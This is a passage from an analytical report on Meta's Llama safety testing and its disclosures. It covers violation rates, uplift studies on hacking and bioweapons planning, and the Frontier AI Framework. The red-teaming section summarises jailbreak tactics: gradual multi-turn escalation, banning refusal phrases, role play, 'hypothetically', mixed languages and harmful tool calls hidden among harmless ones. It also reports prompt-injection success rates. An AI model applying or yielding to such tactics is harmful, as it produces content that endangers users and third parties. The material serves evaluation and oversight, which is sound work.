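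The protection also varied by language. With both checks on, about half of the violations in Italian and Thai still got through, compared with about a seventh in English.

Meta also broke down the English results by category. Using both checks removed every violating answer about elections, defamation, intellectual property, non-violent crime and sexual content, but only 59% of those about child sexual exploitation. These percentages probably rest on very few answers. The three reductions reported for hate (36%, 82% and 91%) match 4, 9 and 10 answers out of 11 after rounding, and most other categories fit similarly small numbers. If so, one or two answers could change a category's result a lot. The change for indiscriminate weapons was 0%, but the model alone may have given no violating answers for the filter to remove.

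### Red teaming in long conversations, other languages and tools

Meta's red team for the July models included experts in cybersecurity, responsible AI, attacks on machine-learning systems, and what Meta calls integrity, which concerns the abuse of online platforms. It also included specialists in particular countries and languages, and experts from inside and outside the company advised on the most serious risks. The team first tested one capability at a time, then several together. For some attacks, it also used software that wrote prompts and revised them over several turns.

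Longer conversations generally produced more harmful output than single questions. A tester could start with a nearly harmless request and ask for slightly more each time, and once the model had begun to write harmful content, it often had trouble stopping. Meta expected this problem to grow as models accepted longer prompts. Testers also told the model not to use the phrases it would need for a refusal, or asked it to add a warning to its answer. The warning seemed to let the model comply while still appearing cautious. Some older tricks still worked, including role play and adding the word "hypothetically".

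Testers found that mixing several languages in one conversation easily led to more violations than using a single one. Prompts in languages with little training data also got past refusals, but the answers were often too poor to be of much use to an attacker. Testers also asked the model to use several tools at once, with a harmful request hidden among harmless ones, and early versions sometimes ran them all. In other tests, they disguised a search query as fragments or code, then asked about the results.

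Meta used these findings to improve its training data and benchmarks. The paper describes which attacks worked, but it does not report how many violating prompts testers found per hour, as Meta did for Llama 2, so readers cannot tell how much harder the attacks became. Several attacks were "pervasive across model checkpoints", meaning they kept working on successive versions. Meta conceded that skilled attackers might still get harmful content out of the released models, especially in languages other than English.

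Meta also checked how often the models repeated their training data word for word, which could expose personal information. The 405B model completed short English passages verbatim 1.13% of the time and the 70B model 0.60%, compared with 0.47% for Llama 2 70B. Meta called these rates low. It had filtered websites likely to contain personal information out of the training data.

### What Meta concluded about critical risks

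Meta's model cards have a separate section on "critical risks", which covers weapons, cyberattacks and child safety. This section is the most relevant to whether Meta should have published the weights, and its contents changed between April and July.

| Risk | April model card | July paper and blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Method only | Conclusion: no significant uplift, low risk from release |
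| Cyberattack | Comparison: similar to or safer than models equally good at coding | Conclusion: no meaningful uplift |
| Child safety | Method only | Method only |

In the April model card, Meta reported that it tested for weapons risks repeatedly during training and ran an uplift test with outside experts. The uplift test used web search as its baseline, but the card does not give the result.

Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the July blog post that accompanied Llama 3.1, reported no "meaningful uplift" from the 405B model in either cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, based partly on uplift studies. In the paper, Meta went slightly further, judging that there was "a low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of chemical or biological attack. The weapons study covered only chemical and biological weapons, while the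 heading in the April model card also named radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

The judgement of "low risk" resembles a risk determination, but Meta did not tie it to a threshold. Neither the paper nor the post states how much uplift would have been too much, or what Meta would have done if it had found more. The thresholds Meta had promised in Seoul were still to come. Meta had kept its April promise to evaluate the 405B model before releasing it, but outsiders could not tell how close the result came to making Meta withhold the model, or whether withholding it had been a realistic possibility.

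The cyber evaluations also covered dangers to the people who build and use Llama products. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the paper on Meta's updated suite of cybersecurity tests, divides eight risks into those facing these people and those facing third parties. When testers asked Llama to misuse a tool that runs code, the 405B model complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B model 3.8%. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeded against the 405B model in 21.7% of attempts. On average, Llama was more vulnerable to it than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro but less vulnerable than the open model Mixtral. Larger Llama models also wrote more insecure code. Meta set no pass mark for these tests either, and it recommended filters to reduce the risks.

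Meta reported that a team of experts tested for child safety risks by trying to draw out harmful material by several methods, and that it used their findings to extend its benchmarks and guide its fine-tuning. In the July post, Meta added that it had sourced its training data with care to keep out sexual material involving children. Meta gave no conclusion about how well the finished model resisted the experts' attempts. It could have reported an overall result without publishing details of the attacks, which there are good reasons to withhold.

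### From a safe model to a safe system

Over 2024, Meta increasingly described Llama as one part of a product and said that safety depended on the whole product. In the April edition of its Responsible Use Guide, Meta recommended that anyone using the base model also use its filter, which at the time was Llama Guard 2. Meta presented this as a way of extending the layers of protection in its own products to its open models. It described the developer as "in the driver seat".

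The July edition gave developers more specific duties. They should add protections suited to the tools they connect, check that those tools come from reputable suppliers, and do their own safety work for any language other than the eight supported ones. Meta's sample implementations had protections on by default, but developers could change this. Meta warned in the guide that without protections on input and output, "it is hard to ensure" that a model will respond properly to adversarial prompts.

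Besides Llama Guard 3, Meta released two smaller protections. Code Shield looks for insecure code in the model's output. Prompt Guard tries to detect attacks in the input. In the paper, Meta reported that Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a data set unlike the ones it had trained on, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless inputs. It caught only 71.4% of the hidden instructions in a test of indirect prompt injection.

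A company building a product has good reason to keep these filters on, but someone who runs the weights without them is not protected. Based on the English figures above, the model alone would give about seven times as many violating answers as it would with both of Llama Guard's checks. Meta also used Llama Guard when it compared the model with the two hosted competitors across languages, so those results do not apply to the model alone.

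Users can also remove the model's own refusals. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that Meta had "run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". Researchers had removed Llama 2's safety training for about $200, and the group saw no evidence that Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 could help develop biological weapons without its safety training. The group had a position to advance, since it wanted Congress to set minimum safety standards, but its objection is a good one. It clearly applies to the violation rates. It may also apply to the uplift studies, but the paper's account of them doesn't specify whether the participants' version of the model still refused requests. If it did, the studies may have understated what an attacker could get from the open weights.

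### Llama 3.2 and 3.3

Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 in four sizes. For the two smallest, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, it relied on earlier results for the most important tests. In the model card, *Llama 3.2 1b*, Meta reasoned that its weapons and cyberattack studies of the larger Llama 3.1 models also applied to these smaller, less capable derivatives. This reasoning is convincing because a model with less knowledge than one already tested is unlikely to give more help with weapons or cyberattacks. On a broad test of knowledge, the two models scored 49.3% and 63.4%, against 69.4% for the smallest Llama 3.1. The card's new advice covered phones and other devices with little memory, for which Meta offered a lighter version of Llama Guard. Meta also told developers to expect a different balance between safety and helpfulness from small models.

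The other two models, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, were the first Llama models that could interpret images. Meta added a section on image reasoning to the September edition of its guide. Images needed their own safety work because text tests can't show whether a model will give harmful answers about a photograph. In the July paper, Meta had described some of this work for image models that were not yet ready for release. It scanned the training images for child sexual abuse material, removed other sexual or violent images, blurred faces, and tested the model with questions about attached images.

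The argument from size would not cover Llama 3.3, which Meta released that December as a single 70-billion-parameter model. It was as large as one of the models in the July weapons study, and better training can make a model more capable without making it larger. The July results would be good evidence about Llama 3.3 only if it was no more capable than the models Meta had tested in the ways that matter for an attack.

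## Studies of whether Llama 3.1 helps attackers

Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta ran two uplift studies with human participants, one on hacking and one on planning chemical or biological attacks. It also had the models attempt phishing and hacking on their own. Meta described the cyber tests in detail but gave the chemical and biological study only five paragraphs, although chemical and biological attacks could do more harm.

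### How an uplift study works

An uplift study needs a comparison group that attempts the task without the model, usually with access to the internet. Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without the model, or have the same people do both. If everyone works without the model first, some may do better with it because they have practised.

The proxy task, a harmless stand-in for the real task, should require similar skills. Researchers also choose how to measure the outcome. They can count how many people finish, which gives a clear result but ignores those who nearly finished. They can also have experts score each attempt, which captures partial progress but depends on the experts' judgement.

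The number of participants limits what a study can detect. Suppose 4 of 20 people complete a task without a model, and 8 of another 20 complete it with one. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but if the model made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in about 30% of such studies. This figure is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if it is below 5%, so they would report "no significant uplift" here. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the p-value would be under 1%, and they would report significant uplift.

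Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. If a model doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, a study with 20 people in each group would detect this only about one time in five, while a study with 100 in each group would detect it more than four times in five. "No significant uplift" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no uplift". To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that their data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

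In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. Of the 77 people with access to leading AI models, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

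### Hacking with and without the 405B model

For the hacking study, Meta advertised for volunteers among its employees. Of the 141 who came forward, 62 finished. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta classed 31 of them as experts because they had experience such as professionally testing companies' defences. The other 31 had technical backgrounds but weren't security specialists, and Meta counted them as novices.

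Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer with the help of a search engine. After a short break, they spent another hour on a different one, with a search engine and a chatbot running Llama 3.1 405B. Meta randomised which computer each person attacked first. It divided the task into four phases: finding out what was running on the target, identifying a weakness, getting in, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study's leader corrected their reports against a record of the commands they typed.

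| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 31 |
| Phases completed with the model, compared with without | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per comparable phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Participants who felt they learned faster with the model | 22 | 17 |

The difference in progress was not significant for either novices or experts. The novices went from about 1.0 completed phases per person to about 1.3, and none took full control of a computer in either hour. The experts were less impressed with the model than the novices were, and one expert found it reassuring that the AI was "as bad as I am" at these exercises.

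Meta explained that the design could have biased the results in either direction. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice might explain some of the novices' gain. But some sessions ran late, which may have put people under time pressure then, and one participant waited for the model to finish long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. Meta also said that it had wanted a larger sample and could detect only large effects. It wrote that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or bias had caused the overall differences.

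In its blog post, Meta reported no meaningful uplift but did not mention that the hacking study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The study is fairly good evidence that the 405B model could not turn a technically minded novice into a competent hacker within an hour. The targets were among the easiest on Hack The Box, the training service that hosted them, and the novices still didn't finish. However, it provides little evidence about someone who spends months learning with the model's help. Most novices felt that they learned faster with it, but this is weak evidence because participants' opinions of the model barely correlated with how much their performance improved.

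### Phishing and hacking by the model itself

Spear phishing uses messages tailored to one person to trick them into compromising their security. To test how well Llama does this, Meta had a language model play the victim, using an invented profile with details such as a job and interests. The model under test tried to win the victim's trust in conversation. Meta ran 250 conversations for each model and had another language model judge them. The test compared Llama with GPT-4 Turbo and two open models, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B.

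Four people also rated a small sample for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written what. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53. The human and automated ratings mostly agreed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the automated judge scored 24% of the 70B model's attempts as successful, but only 14% of the 405B model's. It would be surprising if the smaller model were really better at deceiving people. Meta used the 70B model as both victim and judge, so it may have favoured its own style of writing.

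Meta concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models people could already use. The better comparison for this claim is Qwen 2, because its weights were also public and the judge rated it significantly more successful than the 405B model. GPT-4 Turbo alone would not have been enough, because it is a closed model and OpenAI can cut off a user who runs scams. But comparing models does not measure how much any of them helps a scammer who would otherwise write the messages by hand. Fooling a simulated victim also does not show that a model could fool a person.

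For the autonomous hacking test, Meta connected each model to a computer with standard security tools and had it issue 100 rounds of commands against an isolated Windows machine. Meta completed 23 runs with the 405B model, 20 with the 70B model, 22 with GPT-4 Turbo and 20 with Qwen 2. The Llama models were good at identifying what was running on the network, but all their attempts to exploit a weakness failed, even though their instructions included a working password. None of the four models completed any step that Meta classed as high-risk, though the 405B model and GPT-4 Turbo each completed several medium-risk steps.

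These failures set a lower bound on what the models could do, because Meta used a simple setup and did not ask the models to plan or reason step by step. Meta acknowledged in the paper that a skilled attacker might get further by fine-tuning the model or building better software around it. It also cited Google researchers who had improved models' results on the previous version of Meta's tests by up to 20 times by giving them suitable tools. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 could add such tools at any time.

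The 405B model outperformed the models Meta compared it with at exploiting flaws in very small programs, beating GPT-4 Turbo by about 22%. Meta therefore could not argue here that Llama was no more dangerous than its competitors. It argued instead that these were toy programs and that no AI system had outperformed ordinary tools on real software. That was a fair argument in July 2024, but Meta had now judged one risk by comparing Llama with other models and another by what Llama could do in absolute terms, without explaining in advance which standard would decide the release.

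### Planning a chemical or biological attack

The chemical and biological study was better designed in one respect, because it had separate groups with and without the model. Participants worked in teams of two. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan covering every major stage of a chemical or biological attack.

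The control teams used only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3.1, which could search the web, run code, and consult hundreds of scientific papers. The added tools and papers made the test more realistic, since a serious attacker would probably not rely on a chatbot alone.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans at each of four stages, on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and the likelihood of success. To reduce bias and disagreement among them, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts typically score independently, see a summary of the group's scores, and then revise their own. Meta combined the results into one score per plan and found "no significant uplift" from the model. It got the same result when it analysed the two model sizes separately, and the chemical and biological scenarios separately. These separate analyses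 add little reassurance, because each used only part of the data and so had less power to detect an effect than the whole study.

Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores, the size of the difference between the groups, a p-value or a confidence interval. It reported running a preliminary study and a power analysis to make sure the sample was large enough, but it didn't specify how large an effect the study was meant to detect. The study may have been able to detect a doubling of the score but not a 25% increase.

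There are good reasons to keep the plans and the detailed scoring guide secret, but they don't apply to the number of participants, which other organisations had already published for their own studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review, lists 45 participants in a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and 100 in one by OpenAI. It also found that every study with an internet comparison had reported no significant increase in risk. This makes Meta's result more believable, although several small studies could all miss the same modest effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticised earlier uplift studies for short time limits and for samples as small as 8 to 10 people. Readers can't tell whether the criticism about sample size applies to Meta's study.

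Ho and Berg (2025) noted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Llama 3's uplift trial was text-based and did not capture the practical skills people learn at a laboratory bench. The trial could therefore overstate or understate the risk. A better plan may be useless to a team that can't carry it out, but a model might also help someone fix mistakes in the laboratory, which Meta did not test. Meta's blog post described the trial as a test of whether the model could help people "plan or carry out" attacks, but the study measured only planning.

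### Which version of the model Meta tested

The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta seemed to have tested only its safety-tuned models, although outsiders have shown that people can remove safety fine-tuning from open weights. It considered this too easy a test to boast about.

The group based its objection on Meta's main technical report. The separate cybersecurity paper contains more information about which versions Meta used.

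| Test | Version of Llama | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | "Helpful-only" | No |
| Hacking study with participants | "Unmoderated" 405B | Unclear |
| Autonomous hacking | "Unmoderated" 405B | Unclear |
| Exploiting flaws in small programs | Instruction-tuned | Possibly |
| Chemical and biological planning | Not specified | Unknown |

Meta said it used helpful-only versions for the phishing test so that safety training would not hide what the models could do. This is what the Center for AI Policy wanted, so its objection was wrong about at least one test. Meta did not define "unmoderated", which may mean a model without safety training. But Meta also called Llama Guard a "moderation model", so "unmoderated" may only mean that this filter was off. In the hacking study, the participants' comments that Meta published included complaints about poor suggestions, but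 none about refusals. This suggests that refusals weren't the main obstacle, whichever version Meta used.

The objection remains strongest for the weapons study, which concerned the group most. Meta wrote only that the teams used "Llama 3 models" and did not say whether those models refused requests. Meta plainly understood the problem, since it designed the phishing test to avoid it.

Even testing a helpful-only model would not cover everything an attacker could do with open weights, because someone could also train the model further on specialist material. Meta tested the models as it had trained them, and the papers report no attempt to make them better at harmful tasks through further training.

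### RAND's opposite conclusion

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Meta's. They held dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance from all three to be accurate. They concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

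Much of Brent and McKelvey's argument in their June 2025 preprint, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, is about tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. They argued that researchers can break these skills down into steps that a model can describe, such as obtaining materials and performing procedures. Safety assessments often assume instead that biological weapons require tacit knowledge that a novice could not get from a chatbot. Brent and McKelvey also argued that existing benchmarks overlook the help a model can give to people who are already skilled.

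The commentary *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) uses Anders Breivik as its main historical example. Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist, made a bomb in 2011 without scientific training, relying heavily on online sources and working through unexpected problems himself. This is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work from text. But Breivik didn't use a language model, so his case doesn't show that one would have added anything. It may even suggest that the internet alone is a more dangerous baseline than many people assume.

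The dialogues can show that Llama 3.1 contains accurate information and will provide it, which Meta's published result doesn't settle. But they also had no comparison group, so they can't show that a user would do better with the model than with a search engine and a library, or that a novice could recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. An online essay, *Propaganda or Science*, similarly criticised an earlier experiment on open models and bioterrorism for lacking a control group.

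Meta's study does have a comparison group, but without the numbers it can't rule out a meaningful effect. The two results can therefore both be correct, since Llama 3.1 may give accurate guidance that makes little difference to the plan a team can write in six hours with the internet. The disagreement is about whether the guidance would help someone carrying out such a plan.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence on this point, although it used newer models and did not include Llama. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but only 9 of 153 completed the core sequence. This counts against Brent and McKelvey's view, as the commentary reports it, that Breivik's work was easily more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. On one task, participants with AI struggled to get correct answers because the models often made mistakes. Researchers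 who can already recognize a correct answer might not notice how much these mistakes would hinder a novice.

But the trial also offers some support for RAND's concern. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Practical skill seems to be a real barrier, but AI may lower it somewhat. A determined attacker might also keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

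### What the 2024 results mean for later models

Meta's results are for models from July 2024, and AI systems improved quickly at biological tasks afterwards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering did consistently better than similar models without this training. On one test of finding faults in laboratory protocols, the open reasoning model QwQ-32b scored 21.6%, while the other open models scored below 20%. QwQ-32b has 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

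In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of its own trial of whether AI helps people plan to acquire biological weapons. Participants with its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *AI and biological risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that this was below Anthropic's threshold for significant risk, a fivefold increase. Ho and Berg criticised Anthropic for not explaining where its thresholds came from, but they thought it was largely right to add stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Anthropic and Meta used different tasks and scoring, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, Anthropic's results are a reason not to assume that a finding of no significant uplift in 2024 would hold for a model released a year later.

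Estimates of how much a model helps attackers also depend on the baseline. Meta compared Llama 3.1 with the internet, whereas *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) judged the contribution of Beam, a later model, to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Meta's Frontier AI Framework allows a similar comparison because it includes existing AI models in the baseline.

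## Llama 4 compared with the framework that governed it

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, two months after it published its Frontier AI Framework. They were the first Llama models for which Meta had a written rule against releasing a model above a stated level of risk. In their model card, Meta stated one conclusion about catastrophic risk, in a sentence on cyberattacks, and did not name the framework or any of its thresholds.

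Both models use a mixture of experts, a design new to Llama. Each contains many groups of parameters, known as experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion at a time, so it needs far less computation than if it used them all. Both models accept images as well as text. Scout can take in up to 10 million tokens, nearly 80 times as many as Llama 3.1.

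### The model card and the launch post

Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 each came with a long research paper that contained most of Meta's safety measurements for the model. Meta does not appear to have published one for Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) is an independent summary of public material, despite having a title like that of the Llama 3 paper. The main sources are therefore the model card and Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

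Meta's card for Llama 4 reports a finding on cyberattack risk, but not every copy includes it. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page based on the card, describes the cyberattack tests but not their result. Red Hat's fuller copy, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct*, includes Meta's finding that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". *Meta Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes the same sentence from the card on Meta's GitHub page.

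The most detailed safety passage on the Llama 4 model card describes Meta's aim of making the model refuse fewer harmless requests and stop moralising. Meta offered developers a sample instruction telling the model never to "use phrases that imply moral superiority". This continued the work on false refusals in Llama 3. But the card gives no violation rate or false refusal rate, so readers can't tell from it whether the model became better at recognising harm or simply refused less.

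Meta also wrote on the model card that it had tested common uses, such as chatbots and questions about images, on systems that combined Llama with Llama Guard 3. It did not publish the results, which would have described the model with a filter that people who download the weights can leave out.

*The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta's launch post, introduces Generative Offensive Agent Testing (GOAT) and describes it as a way to simulate attackers of medium skill over several turns of conversation. This seems a sensible response to the red teaming of Llama 3.1, in which long conversations produced more harmful output than single questions. The model card does not report how often such attacks succeeded against Llama 4.

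### The framework's steps and Meta's disclosures

The table lists the steps in Meta's framework and what Meta disclosed about each one for Llama 4. Where the last column has a gap, Meta may still have carried out the step without disclosing it.

| Step | Promise in the framework | Disclosure for Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Compare the planned model with Meta's own and other developers' models, to choose tests and track progress | Benchmark scores beside earlier Llamas; unnamed "peer models" in the cyber tests |
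| Threat modelling | Hold periodic exercises, and an extra one if the model may go well beyond the frontier | Exercises on cyberattacks; no mention of any on chemical or biological weapons |
| Risk assessment | Document risks, mitigations and remaining risks by category | Three areas of critical risk; no assessment |
| Evaluations | Test for the capabilities that the threat scenarios require, and test further if the model has them | Kinds of test; one conclusion, on cyberattacks; no scores |
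| Mitigations | Choose them to suit the risks, the test results and the form of release | Safety fine-tuning and optional filters; no measure of their effect |
| Residual risk | Assess the risk that remains after mitigation | No assessment |
| Leadership decision | Approve the release, or require more testing or mitigation | The release itself; no threshold and no names |

Meta's account of the cyber tests follows the framework closely. Meta wrote on the model card that it tested whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks, find and exploit vulnerabilities, and automate "harmful workflows". These match the framework's three catastrophic cyber outcomes if "harmful workflows" refers to fraud. That seems likely because the framework's fraud scenario involves automating a whole scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money. The card also uses the framework's vocabulary of threat modelling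 and catastrophic outcomes. This is decent evidence that the testers were working from the framework, but it does not show how well the model did.

The passage on weapons is much less detailed. Meta wrote that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help attackers plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it did not report the results. In July 2024, before adopting the framework, Meta had published its conclusion that Llama 3.1 provided no significant uplift, so it disclosed less on this subject under the framework than before. The card's heading also covers radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but the text describes no tests of those.

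Meta did not mention an uplift study for Llama 4 either. The framework makes one optional, depending on the results of simpler capability tests. Meta may have stopped after the simpler tests because Llama 4 did poorly on them, or it may have run an uplift study without publishing the results.

Maverick's capabilities gave Meta reason to look more closely at its risks. The framework's examples of relevant capabilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the ability to interpret scientific data such as images. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Maverick scored 69.8%, against 49.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Maverick can also read images, which the 405B model could not. Meta had reasonably applied its 405B uplift studies to the Llama 3.2 models because they were much smaller, but that reasoning does not extend to Maverick, which did better on science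 questions than the 405B model.

Meta also did not fully explain how it applied the framework's general approach to mitigations to Llama 4. Under the framework, mitigations depend on the test results and the planned release. On the model card, Meta described safety fine-tuning and filters, both of which a user of open weights can remove, but did not say whether its judgement about catastrophic risk depended on either. The framework also gives staged release as an example of a mitigation. Meta published the weights of both models on the same day, though its licence excluded people and companies based in the European Union.

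### The "moderate" rating that a reader must infer

The framework permits release only at the moderate threshold. So if the framework applied to Llama 4 and Meta followed it, the leadership team must have rated both models moderate by 5 April 2025.

The inference is valid, but it assumes that Meta complied with its framework, so it can't also be evidence that Meta complied. Outsiders would have drawn the same inference if Meta had ignored the framework and released the same models. A published determination would commit Meta to a claim, though it wouldn't prove that Meta had assessed the models well. If outside researchers later found that Llama 4 gave significant uplift to attackers, they could point to the determination and ask how Meta had reached it.

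The inferred moderate rating also does not show whether Meta found too little capability to matter, or found significant uplift and then reduced the risk with mitigations, which the framework allows. The difference may not matter much for a closed model as long as the mitigations hold, but it matters a great deal for open weights, because a rating that depended on fine-tuning could stop being accurate once someone retrained the model.

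The sentence about cyber risk is a partial determination. It clearly states that Llama 4 does not plausibly enable a catastrophe in that one domain, but it does not use the framework's test for a moderate rating, which is that the model "would not provide significant uplift" towards a threat scenario. Meta defines a high-risk model as one that does provide significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Read literally, the finding could therefore fit either rating. Meta presumably meant moderate, since it released the models, but the reader has to infer this from the release.

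The word "introduce" is also ambiguous. Meta could have meant that Llama 4 was too weak to enable a catastrophe, or that it added nothing to the risk from models that were already available. Only the first would be reassuring regardless of how dangerous competitors' models were. Meta tested "peer models" alongside Llama 4 but did not publish their names or scores, so readers cannot tell from the card which meaning Meta intended.

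### A published rating five months later

In September 2025, Meta released the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model outside the Llama line that writes and reasons about software. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those of existing AI models. *CWM* (2025), the paper on the model itself, placed it within the framework's "moderate" threshold for both cyber risks and chemical and biological risks. Meta had not made this kind of statement about Llama 4, which was covered by the same framework.

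Meta compared Code World Model with three capable open models: Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It found that the new model generally did no better, and inferred that releasing it would add little risk. Because Maverick was one of the comparison models, Meta ended up publishing the kind of risk scores for Llama 4 that it had left off the card. The table gives some of these scores, taken from the May 2026 version of *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

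| Test | Maverick | Code World Model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge with possible use in weapons | 86.4% | 78.1% | Not given |
| Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 41.8% | 32.7% | 33.0% |
| Practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens | 39.4% | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 27.3% | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 15.9% | 17.7% | Not given |
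| Professional-level hacking challenges | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 | Not given |
| Hack The Box machines fully compromised | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not given |
| Exploits of flaws in compiled programs | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | Not given |

The hacking results support Meta's April finding. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every challenge. On the Hack The Box machines, Meta gave the model detailed information about the target and its weaknesses. When the model failed a step, Meta supplied the answer and let it try the next one. Maverick still did not take over any machine, although it completed 54.2% of the intermediate steps on average, the most of the four models. A model with that record is far from able to break into a well-defended company by itself. Meta gave the models only basic tools, as it had in 2024, and conceded that better tools might reveal more ability.

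The biology results are more worrying, because Maverick scored above the human experts on all three tests in the table that have an expert score. The margins of error are wide, though, and only its lead in molecular biology clearly exceeds them. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests, all four models did worse than experts at debugging protocols and working with genetic sequences. These are also written tests, so they can't show that a novice with Maverick could do the laboratory work, which most participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues found very hard. Still, in April Meta had published a conclusion about hacking but none about biology, although Maverick turned out to be weak at hacking and stronger in biology. Meta may not have run these particular tests before releasing Llama 4, but it had run some tests and knew the results.

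Code World Model's moderate rating cannot be applied to Maverick. Meta argued that Code World Model was no more capable than open models that people could already download. Maverick was one of those models, and it beat Code World Model on most of the biology tests. To justify Maverick's release in the same way, Meta would have needed to compare it with the open models available in April 2025. Those did not include Qwen3-Coder or gpt-oss-120b, which both came out later that year. This case shows how the framework's baseline can drift, because Meta released Maverick without a published rating and then used it as part of the standard for rating the next model.

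The Code World Model report has a serious weakness of its own. Meta did not test what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that an attacker would not be "an expert in large language model development". This assumption is hard to defend for open weights, because one skilled person could remove the refusals, or train the model further on dangerous material, and publish the result for people without those skills. Refusals probably did not distort the biology scores much, since Meta saw few of them. Meta acknowledged that tests with malicious fine-tuning would be more complete and planned to include them in future.

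### Whether the framework covered Llama 4

The framework supports conclusions about Llama 4 only if it applied to that model. Its introduction includes models that match the most advanced ones without surpassing them, but its glossary excludes such models. Whether Llama 4 qualified therefore depends on which definition is used and which models it is compared with.

Meta's marketing was mixed on whether Llama 4 was at the frontier. Meta presented Scout as better than Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Mistral 3.1, which were small or inexpensive models far from the frontier. It made bolder claims for Maverick. Promptfoo's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page of security tests from a software company, reproduces Meta's statement that Maverick exceeded "comparable models like GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0" and was competitive with DeepSeek v3.1 on coding and reasoning. Meta reserved the comparison with GPT-4.5,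 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro for Behemoth, a much larger model that helped to train Maverick and that Meta never released.

GPQA Diamond scores are a useful check because the framework treats advanced scientific knowledge as relevant to weapons. Maverick's 69.8% was close to the developers' own figures for GPT-4.5 (71.4%) and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning (68.0%). But in March 2025 Google had reported 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which, unlike Maverick, is a reasoning model. Maverick therefore roughly matched the best models that answered without extended reasoning, but was well behind the best models overall.

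Meta also advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, the score belonged to an "experimental chat" version. The score measures which answers people prefer, so it is a poor guide to whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

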